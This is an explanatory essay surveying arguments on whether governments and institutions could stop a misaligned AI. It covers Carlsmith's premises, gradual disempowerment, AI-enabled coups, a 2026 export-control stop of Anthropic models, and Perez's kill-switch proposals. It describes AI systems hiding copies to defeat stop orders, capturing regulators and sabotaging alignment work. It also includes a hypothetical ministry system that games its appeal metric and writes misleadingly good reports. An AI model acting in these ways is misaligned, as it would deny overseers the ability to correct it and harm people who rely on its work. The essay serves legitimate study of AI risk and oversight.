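According to a critical review of their book in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. If the difference in capability were that large, humanity would almost certainly lose. But the comparison does not show that the difference would become that large before people intervened.

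Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act before a superintelligence exists, because they think a stop order issued afterward would be too late. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes their view that people could learn to align AI by trial and error, much as they learned to fly, except that the first serious failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. MIRI calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not intervene to halt development, and its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% without an aggressive policy response soon.

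Carlsmith is less sure that such a system would win. He discusses many ways it might gain power, including stealing money, hiring people, hacking computers and building weapons, but he also identifies practical obstacles. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and large construction projects are hard to hide. An AI skilled at hacking would still have to beat the defences that exist at the time, and the defenders may have AI systems too. An AI that outperforms the best individual at a task may not outperform the best organisations using the best technology, a distinction Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on.

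Carlsmith thinks many misaligned systems could leave people with no say even if they competed with one another and none took over the world by itself, just as humans dominate chimpanzees without any single human ruling them. He also suggests that a system might target institutions by lobbying, capturing regulators, preventing certain kinds of monitoring, or spreading enough mistrust to weaken a society's response. Any of these, if successful, would make officials less likely to issue an effective stop order.

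### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to estimate the probability of the same premises. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, paid for the exercise.

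| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
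| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of almost all humans | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's overall figure is the product of his six estimates. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The superforecasters estimated their overall figure of 1% separately, and multiplying their figures for the six premises gives only about 0.2%.

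The probability of the fifth premise is an estimate of how likely institutions are to fail to correct the problem in time. By then, misaligned systems have caused more than $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He puts the probability at 40%, which leaves a 60% chance that people would still prevent the failures from growing into permanent disempowerment. The superforecasters put it at 5%, which leaves a 95% chance. If success depended on a single chain of the four links, each equally likely to hold, Carlsmith's figure would correspond to about 88% per link and theirs to nearly 99%. In reality many institutions would make many attempts, but the comparison shows how reliable the superforecasters expect the overall response to be.

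Carlsmith is hopeful because people could learn from failures and limit the technology. A laboratory that noticed its AI opening a Bitcoin wallet could shut it down. After larger failures, companies might recall products, legislatures might pass new laws, and governments might agree to ban some systems. Countries have held back from powerful technologies before. Several, including the United States, cut back on nuclear power after serious accidents, and societies have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

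Carlsmith also sees several ways correction could fail. AI capabilities might improve too quickly for people to learn from each failure. Safe systems might cost more or perform worse, which would put careful companies and governments at a disadvantage. A misaligned system might behave well for years after deployment, until other failures had disrupted society enough to make defiance worthwhile. He cites climate change as a case in which warnings were not enough. A scientist calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem continued to grow.

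He illustrates the pressure to keep using dangerous systems with imaginary chimpanzees, genetically engineered to be cleverer than people, who would design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. Many people would want their help during a pandemic, or once a rival had begun using them, even if they knew the chimpanzees would seize power given the chance. Officials who used their legal power to stop a dangerous AI system would likewise have to give up its benefits.

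Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree about correction even more than their estimates for the fifth premise suggest. The fourth premise also depends on correction, since Carlsmith says that people might respond to warning shots before the damage reached $1 trillion. The joint probability of the fourth and fifth premises is 26% on his figures and 1.25% on the superforecasters', a twentyfold difference. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than he was about the first three premises, which concern whether people would build such systems and how hard it would be to make them safe, so their optimism is mainly about how the world would respond.

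The superforecasters' estimates deserve to be taken seriously because superforecasters have good records, though these are better established for short-term questions. Carlsmith said he had moved only somewhat towards their estimates because most of their written arguments did not persuade him. He also noted that the sixth premise is largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill may not help. He acknowledges a weakness in his own estimates too, since the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it.

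Both sets of figures are also several years old. Someone who now considered the first two premises settled would multiply only the other four, getting about 10% from Carlsmith's 2021 figures and 0.3% from the superforecasters'. Progress in AI therefore does little to narrow the gap between them.

Splitting an argument into premises and multiplying their probabilities can distort the overall estimate. People may hesitate to give any one premise a very high probability, which lowers the product, and when judging a later premise they may find it hard to fully imagine that all the earlier ones have come true. Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises holding, so Carlsmith treats his product as a lower bound.

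### Whether useful power is power that a system would pursue

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that this shows AI systems would pursue it, let alone so far that humanity permanently loses control. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might similarly have mistaken goals without being willing to sacrifice everything else to them. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly, for example, would be misaligned but not dangerous.

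This is a good objection to the idea that any misalignment leads to catastrophe, and Carlsmith accepts part of it. His example is a system that runs an electrical grid and wrongly sends electricity only to one town during certain storms. It might never consider seeking power for itself, perhaps because training had discouraged such plans. But he thinks this would be delicate to achieve in a system that understands how useful power is and plans around a mistaken goal. The bank example also relies on values that Thorstad already has, and the dispute is over whether training would reliably give an AI similar scruples.

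Thorstad thinks language models offer some reassurance. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong. Older examples of AI systems pursuing mistaken goals often involved much simpler programs with no comparable understanding of what people wanted.

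One reply, from Carlsmith's discussion of testing, is that a capable system would know the right answer whether or not it intended to act on it, so a good answer shows understanding more clearly than motivation. The blackmail simulations that Pierucci and colleagues cite suggest that a model can know the right answer without being motivated to act on it. They do not show that a model would sacrifice humanity to reach a goal, and Thorstad is right that that claim would require much stronger evidence.

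He also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most goals favour keeping options open. In a simplified version, an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and choose one of three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, shutdown is the best choice only a quarter of the time, because it offers only one of the four.

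Thorstad replies by adding a harmless option called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave. It has twelve outcomes, such as counting different flocks of sheep. By the same method of counting, Dreamland contains the best of the sixteen outcomes 75% of the time. If the method reliably predicted behaviour, developers could make most AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. That seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting outcomes are much the same, but then the number of outcomes is weak evidence about shutdown too.

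He adds that developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. A person raised to help others is likely to prefer helping an old woman across the street to robbing her, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Similarly, training could make an AI much more likely to accept shutdown than a count of possible goals would suggest. This is a strong reply to the mathematical argument, but it leaves open how well training works, which only evidence about actual systems can settle.

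Thorstad also argues that a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't show that a system would try to disempower humanity. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, has argued that removing people from power might even reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer other agents to deal with. But an AI could defeat a stop order without seeking to rule the world, for example by hiding copies of itself so that it could go on cutting delivery costs.

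In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little about a particular system unless one knows its goals. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In the off-switch example, even a robot that cared nothing for human wishes did better by asking permission when its chance of success was below 60%. Institutions that keep a system's chance of success low would therefore weaken both its reason and its ability to defy them.

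## The case that institutions would give way gradually

Institutions could also lose control without any AI system trying to defeat them. On this view, governments and companies hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better. Once they no longer need the cooperation of the people they used to rely on, those people lose their leverage. Parliaments and courts keep their legal powers, but by the time they object to what an AI system is doing, they can do little about it.

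The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, and he thought this could cause a slow catastrophe, which he called "going out with a whimper". He also described a "bang", in which training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and society suddenly breaks down. He doubted that a catastrophe would begin with a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise.

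*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the case that institutions would give way slowly and gave the process its usual name. Gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to seek power or deceive anyone. Each system could do roughly what its operator asked while people as a whole lost the ability to command resources or influence events. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

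### Why governments listen to citizens

People influence governments openly by voting and protesting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also have a less visible and perhaps more important influence, because states need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. This need gave even autocratic governments a reason to educate people and respect some of their rights, which Kulveit and colleagues think helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

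About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would go to the owners of AI systems instead, and governments would raise more of their taxes from those owners.

An invented example shows how this could change a government's decisions. Suppose a government collects 100 in revenue, 80 of it from taxes on people's work. It wants a policy that is worth 30 to it and that most citizens oppose. If citizens can credibly threaten to withhold half their work, the policy would cost the government 40, so it backs down. Now suppose the laws and voting rights stay the same, but AI takes over most jobs, and taxes on AI profits replace all but 20 of the revenue from human work. The same strike would cost only 10, so the government goes ahead. It would do so once taxes on human work fell below 60.

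The writer Andy Masley makes a similar point about democracy in general in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* Most people today produce something of economic value and can withdraw from important systems if someone threatens their political power. He thinks AI could erode this interdependence and leave powerful people with less reason to respect voters. Most warnings about AI and democracy are instead about threats such as deepfakes and swarms of bots, which, as *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out, manipulate information within a political system but leave its underlying balance of power much the same.

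### Why people would go along with it

This could happen even if nobody wants it. A company that has people check every decision may lose customers to a faster competitor, and a country that relies on human analysts and soldiers may fall behind a rival. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. The number of people able to do a job could therefore fall before AI can do it well.

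Attempts to protect people can create new forms of dependence. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have enough to live on, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. The companies profiting from AI could also spend money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

### What officials would see

Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. A parliamentary committee can question a civil servant about a decision, but it may need another AI system to make sense of a decision made by AI.

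*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this to an imperial court in which the ruler keeps the throne but the secretariat runs the state. Someone who chooses which reports a minister sees and drafts the replies strongly influences what the minister objects to. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) extends the worry to the public, whose beliefs AI systems may shape before public institutions have identified a new narrative.

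A system trained on ministers' ratings of its summaries might learn to leave out bad news without any plan to mislead them. If a ministry, its auditor and a parliamentary committee used the same model, they might all miss the same problem.

### A ministry that cannot afford to stop

Imagine a ministry whose 10,000 caseworkers decide 500,000 benefit claims a month, about 50 each. At first an AI system drafts the decisions and the caseworkers approve them. They rarely change anything, so the ministry lets the system decide simple claims by itself, and later almost all claims. It stops replacing caseworkers who leave. After five years only 500 remain, mostly to handle appeals, and the ministry has closed its training programme. Each step has saved money and shortened waiting times.

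The ministry judges the system partly by how often claimants win appeals. The system has learned to keep that number low by refusing people who are unlikely to appeal, such as those who are seriously ill or have trouble reading. It wrongly refuses 10,000 people a month, or 2% of claims. The monthly reports look good because few of these people complain and the system writes the reports. Eventually a charity notices a pattern, and an auditor confirms it.

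The minister is appalled, and the law allows her to suspend the system immediately. But her 500 caseworkers can decide only 25,000 claims a month. Suspending the system would leave 475,000 people a month without a decision to protect 10,000 from a wrong one. Even a minister who cared only about claimants might leave it running.

Her other options are not much better:

- She could keep paying everyone who already receives benefits, but this would not help new applicants.
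- She could hire caseworkers, but training thousands of them might take a year or more, and few people are left to teach them.
- She could buy a different system, but she would have too few experts to check whether it was any better.

So she asks the supplier to fix the fault and leaves the system on. If the number of caseworkers later falls to 200, they could decide only 10,000 claims a month, and the next minister would find it even harder to suspend the system.

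Officials in this example found out late, but they had the legal power to stop the system. It never resisted, and it would have stopped if they had used that power. They did not use it because stopping the system would have hurt the people they wanted to protect. The result also depended on the ministry's staffing decisions. With 3,000 caseworkers, the ministry could have decided 150,000 claims a month, which might have covered the most urgent ones.

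Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically demanded money from welfare recipients, resembles part of this process. According to *The Chancellor Trap*, officials presumed that the debts were correct and left recipients to prove otherwise, which made it almost impossible for poor people to challenge the demands. The paper argues that the system shielded the cabinet from the effects of its policy, and that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. That comparison is hard to test, and Robodebt used simple income averaging rather than advanced AI. The government eventually abandoned the scheme, so Robodebt is better evidence that automation can delay a correction than that it can prevent one.

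Dependence could become harder to reverse if the AI systems opposed a change. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI workers together could stop anyone who tried to take it back. Stopping people would require systems that resist them, as in the case for a capable AI defeating its overseers, but the ministry's problem arises even if the systems don't resist.

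### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Governments act through people, who can refuse to obey. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. If the state badly mistreats the part of the population its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. A soldier can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a civil servant can refuse to sign an unlawful order. A leader who expects such refusals may never give the order in the first place.

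Suppose an illegal order needs 20 officials to carry it out, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If AI does the work of 18 of them, only two people could refuse, and the chance that both obey rises to 81%. Real refusals are not independent, since people watch what their colleagues do, and in many historical cases enough people obeyed. But a leader who needs fewer people is still less likely to be refused by one of them.

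Kulveit and colleagues think governments will want AI partly because a controlled AI system would not build its own power base or challenge a leader out of personal conviction. They also expect AI surveillance to help governments predict and prevent unrest, which would make revolution less viable as a last resort.

In 2025 the researcher Tom Davidson and his colleagues wrote about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. People who plan a coup today have to win over soldiers and officials, or at least persuade them not to interfere. They would need far fewer allies if AI systems did those jobs. The coup could be quick, but years of gradually replacing people with AI might have made it possible. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson regards such coups as a greater danger than gradual disempowerment because they would concentrate power more and might leave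 too little time to respond.

An AI-enabled coup could also help a misaligned AI, since the coup's leaders would have to trust AI systems with weapons and command while removing many of the people who might restrain those systems. Even without a coup, a government whose police and data-centre guards were AI systems would have to rely on them to enforce an order to stop an AI.

Developers could try to preserve the check by training AI soldiers and clerks to refuse illegal orders, as supporters of law-following AI propose. Such systems might refuse more consistently than people do. But whoever controlled their training could remove that tendency from all of them at once, which nobody can do with human soldiers and clerks.

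### Whether voters could protect their influence

Arbel and colleagues reply that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a serious objection, especially for the next few years, while governments still need human workers and soldiers. Voters could use that time to pass laws that protect them later. *Position* (2026) proposes that legislatures pass a "token tax" on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

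Davidson suggests giving everyone money from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the returns. This would give people an income that did not depend on a new government decision every year. Kulveit replied in the comments that the state would still have to enforce property rights, and Davidson answered that it already does. He is right, but a worker who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, while someone who lives entirely on investments has no wage to fall back on and no labour to withhold in protest.

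Voting could also continue while voters had less influence over the result. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman imagines an AI that shifts public opinion within weeks, drafts a ballot initiative for mass deportations and organises the campaign for signatures. The scenario's importance depends on how persuasive AI is in practice. Courts might not be enough to correct such problems. Professor Haggard told the European Center for Populism Studies that courts act as checks only as far as people support them in that role.

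### The evidence from oil states

Countries that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test because their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think such governments can keep elites and the army loyal by distributing the money, and have less need to listen to everyone else.

Oil-rich countries have a mixed record. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to pay for extensive public services while giving citizens little political power. *Position* claims that most citizens of these two countries and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway was a strong democracy before it found its great oil wealth and remains one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a large source of revenue that doesn't depend on most people's work.

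Norway and the Gulf states still need people to staff their hospitals, companies and armed forces, though, even if many of the Gulf's workers come from abroad. Oil replaces some tax revenue, but AI might also replace the workers and soldiers. The oil states therefore show that a government can become less dependent on taxpayers without abandoning them, but not what would happen if a government hardly needed people at all.

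### Whether the owners would stay in charge

Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way, but doubts that everyone would. If people stopped earning wages, those who owned companies and data centres would still receive the profits and could have AI systems invest the money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. He expects a few dozen people to control the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful, the systems would warn them that they were about to lose control, and they would have a strong reason to coordinate to prevent it. Davidson guesses that, if researchers solve alignment, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

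Kulveit doubts that people with formal power would necessarily keep real power. English kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. Today His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in them. Kulveit thinks that leaders of states and large corporations are often more like servants of their institutions than masters, and that government AI systems would serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge.

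Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later overthrew James II, and the French Revolution gave the remaining kings another reason to compromise. This weakens the comparison because it suggests that people in power usually notice when they are losing it and fight back.

Competition among AI systems and their owners might stop any one of them from taking over, but it would not necessarily preserve a role for people. If the companies with the least human oversight kept winning, competition would reduce oversight across the economy. Davidson tried to make the strongest case for this scenario. He imagined about 20 leading companies in several rival blocs selling AI systems that gave users an advantage over other people but diverted more than 99% of the value to useless projects. Users would adopt beliefs that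 justified this, and companies would stop offering AI that told users the truth. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such large cultural changes were unlikely.

He also questions whether misaligned AI systems would work well enough to keep people's trust while still serving them poorly for the years it would take institutions to give way. During that time, millions of AI systems could be working on alignment. They might solve it, unless they were sabotaging the work, in which case the danger would come from systems that seek power.

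Davidson's objection is persuasive about the people at the top but less reassuring about legislators, judges and regulators. If a few executives and heads of government kept control, they might be able to stop a misaligned AI, but a parliament's objection would matter only if those leaders agreed with it.

### Whether people would resist in time

Others doubt that people would accept this quietly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that would worsen it but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for protection from AI. Jedlička expects larger movements if many skilled professionals lose their jobs, since these workers may be better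 placed to organise. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide process of disempowerment less likely.

These are good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth or universal, but weaker reasons to think resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes also work best while the employer still needs the strikers. Countries that adopted AI slowly might show others how to keep people in charge, or they might come under pressure to catch up with military rivals.

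Davidson thinks people would have time to understand a gradual problem and respond to it, perhaps with help from AI. That is plausible where people can easily reverse a decision. In the ministry, however, the caseworkers left during the same years that the evidence improved, so the minister became less able to act on the problem as she learned more about it.

Some people might not want to resist at all. Commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett suggested that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view, and noted that few people regret the aristocracy's decline during the Industrial Revolution. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, which might make them better than people do. Neither argument helps a policymaker who has seen what a system is doing and wants to stop it.

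## The case that the means of stopping AI must be built first

People who hold the fourth view think officials can be a real check on a misaligned system, but only if legislators have already given them the power to stop it, companies have kept the means to carry out the order, and everyone else can cope while the system is off. By the time the minister learned that her benefits system was refusing sick people, her ministry had too few caseworkers to manage without it, though it could have kept enough a few years earlier. People who hold this view think officials who need to stop an AI will often be in the same position.

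Perez makes this case most fully, as a question of law. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which is far more pessimistic about AI than Perez, made a similar case to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, he said countries should build the technical, institutional and legal capability for an off-switch now, although he saw no political will to use one. His off-switch would halt the development of more advanced AI, while Perez is mainly concerned with systems that are already running.

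### The stop of June 2026

The export-control order of June 2026 showed that the US government can stop a leading AI model within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical effect a global kill switch in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

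The government had the means to stop the models but no agreed rules for doing so. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. The government published neither its order nor the legal basis for it, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The defence secretary, whose department was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Rozenshtein concluded that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process.

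Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method. Perez thinks a staged return based on evidence was sensible, but no AI law required it.

Existing institutions arguably improvised successfully in June, but the conditions were favourable. One American company controlled both models, it obeyed the letter, and the models did not resist. An export rule would be much less useful against an agent whose parts ran on several firms' computers.

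### Four questions about any stop

Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" is misleading because a switch is only a device. Whether people can stop a dangerous machine also depends on the rules and organisations around the device. He asks four questions about any stop:

- What can people stop, how quickly, and what damage would the stop itself do?
- Who may stop it, and who can challenge that decision?
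- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts when people decide whether that evidence exists?

In June, nobody doubted that Anthropic could cut off access to its models, but the company and the government disagreed about the other three questions. Perez compares the answers for an AI agent with those for three older technologies.

| | What people can stop | Who may stop it | What evidence is enough | Whose knowledge counts |
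|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A danger people can see | Anyone's |
| Chemical plant | The process, in a set order, because an abrupt stop is dangerous | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Readings beyond limits that experts set in advance | Certified experts' and regulators' |
| Railway | A train, in coordination with others on the line | Passengers can raise an alarm; drivers and controllers decide what to do | Signals that the rule book defines for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
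| AI agent | Some of its parts, while its earlier actions remain in effect | The developer, the deployer and infrastructure firms, each for its own part | Mostly whatever the company judges sufficient | Developers', deployers' and users', with no means of combining it |

Even an escalator's stop button helps only if someone presses it. The escalator near Boston already had one when a rider died there. After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency stops. When the same escalator caught another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though one rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

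Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent, so engineers work out a safe order for shutting things down. The person who notices the danger may also lack the authority to order a shutdown. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one. An AI agent raises both problems. Stopping it halfway through a task could leave payments or instructions unfinished, and the hospital or bank that first notices a fault may have no authority over the model.

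Railways had to coordinate a stop among many people. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book set out who should act, what signals meant and what to do if communication failed. The guard of a stalled train in London had to walk back at least three quarters of a mile and clip small explosives to the rail. The next train's wheels would set them off, and its driver had to stop when he heard the bang. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

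A successful stop can also become dangerous later. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Firefighters dealing with a locomotive fire shut off the engine, as railway instructions directed, but the engine had been supplying the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and 47 people died. Canadian and US regulators responded with new rules for securing stopped trains.

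### Whether laws usually come first

These examples show that law can make stopping a machine more reliable, but most of the rules came after people had been hurt. In 1893, more than half a century after American railways began running, Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes, which let the engineer control the speed of the whole train. Europe's rules on major chemical hazards followed a toxic release at Seveso in Italy in 1976, and lawmakers revised them after disasters at Bhopal and Toulouse. Perez is asking legislators to prepare for AI before a comparable disaster, which they have seldom done for other technologies.

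The 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX better illustrates a power that existed before anyone needed it. Faulty flight-control software had contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air plane and an Ethiopian Airlines plane. China grounded the model on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. Because the FAA already had a statutory power to issue emergency orders, it could ban the planes without asking a court or waiting for investigators to establish the cause.

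The order also began a repair process in which Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and regulators had to review the aircraft again. The FAA set no date for the planes' return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, about twenty months after the order, once it had specified the work each plane needed before it could fly. Perez wants the same sequence for AI, with a quick stop on preliminary evidence followed by a repair that somebody else checks.

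But even this well-prepared regulator acted only after the second crash, and later than every other major regulator. It also knew which airlines flew the planes, and none of the planes could copy itself or hide a fault from inspectors. A government would have none of these advantages against an AI agent running from copied weights.

Shutdown powers can also do damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, partly because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, and the government issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order to stop all AI agents because one had failed could draw the same criticism. That is a reason to decide in advance how much evidence officials need and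 how narrow their orders should be.

### What happened in the recorded incidents

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database helps explain why nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of cases. He first used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to screen 1,400 incidents and exclude the 187 in which AI was not central to the harm. For the other 1,213, he used the models to record what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. He settled most of the models' disagreements with rules he had set in advance and decided some of the hard cases himself.

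Perez does not count withdrawing a system as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but nobody had interrupted the harm.

Companies, public agencies, courts and infrastructure providers carried out 209 of the 241 stops, and automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for the other 32. People stopped autonomous systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that were not agents. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because such systems are more dangerous.

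In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed for it was missing. Perez separates cases where the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require their use from cases where someone would have had to build the means.

| Kind of harm | Stop possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
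|---|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 286 | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 143 | 129 | 14 |
| Economic, such as fraud | 139 | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 64 | 13 | 51 |
| Total | 632 | 506 | 126 |

Of the 632 incidents, 35 involved AI agents, and the technical means of stopping the system were missing in 30 of those. If this pattern holds, giving officials more power would often achieve little against an autonomous system, because nobody could carry out an order to stop it.

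These numbers call for caution. The two models agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mostly because they were hard or important, and changed five. The database also contains only publicly reported incidents.

The finding about legal authority also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to classify cases of deepfakes and similar AI-generated content on online platforms as legal gaps, because no law required anyone to remove it across borders. But he also accepts that platforms cannot reliably screen such content before it appears, so the gap could reasonably count as technical. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Classifying all 249 as technical would reduce the legal share from 80% to about 41%.

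The finding about agents depends much less on that rule, but it is based on few cases. Of the 30 agents that nobody had the technical means to stop, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. The study is therefore weak evidence about the software agents that people worried about loss of control have in mind.

### What present rules require

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping it possible. Three of these, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, are aimed at an AI system in operation. The other four cover measures such as suspending a service or ending a customer's licence. None of the forty explains how several firms should coordinate a stop, what records they must keep and when the system may run again.

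Governments can stop more AI than Perez's count of seven out of forty suggests, but often through laws written for other purposes. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and several others are voluntary standards or company policies that were never meant to bind anyone. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. California used its powers over driverless cars to suspend Cruise's permits in 2023, and the June order against Anthropic relied on export controls.

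Companies have begun building their own tools. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Salesforce's MuleSoft has developed "Agent Kill Switch", a product that cuts off resources agents need. Such a tool could help a business control its own agents, but a regulator could use it only if the law required the business to cooperate.

### What Perez would build

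Perez borrows the structure of his proposal from climate policy, which tries both to limit warming and to prepare for the warming that happens anyway. He uses "risk reduction" for measures that make a stop more likely to work and "adaptation" for measures that limit the harm if the stop fails.

To reduce risk, every firm that controls part of an agentic system would have to remain able to stop that part and do so when ordered. The firms would agree on a plan before deployment. A public agency could also order the companies that supply computing and connections to interrupt a particular activity, but only to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to give reasons, disturb other users as little as possible, expire after a short time unless renewed, and say what must happen before the system could restart. The companies could ask for a prompt review. Outside evaluators would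 have a legal right to examine the evidence, so that officials did not have to rely on the developer's account.

A power like this could fall into the wrong hands. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory kill switch would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Perez recognises the danger that someone might impersonate an official and shut down a system that people need. He would have equipment outside the agent's control check who sent each command and whether that person was authorised to send it.

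For adaptation, he proposes four main protections:

- Physical equipment that an agent controls would have a manual stop that anyone could use. A child alone with an overheating oven could then turn it off without a password.
- Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without the AI. The benefits ministry, for example, would have had to keep more caseworkers.
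- Some actions would take effect only after a delay, so that people could reverse them.
- Institutions would keep copies of essential records where the agent could not change them.

Delaying an AI agent's actions gives people time to cancel them. Suppose a faulty agent sends $1 million a minute to the wrong accounts, and people take three hours to notice and stop it. If the payments are final immediately, $180 million is lost, but if the bank holds each payment for 24 hours, it can recover all of the money. Even if people took 30 hours, only the first six hours of payments would go through, and the loss would be $360 million instead of $1.8 billion. The drawback is that every honest payment of that kind would also take a day, which is why Perez would limit delays to actions that could do serious harm.

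### Whether this would stop a system that plans ahead

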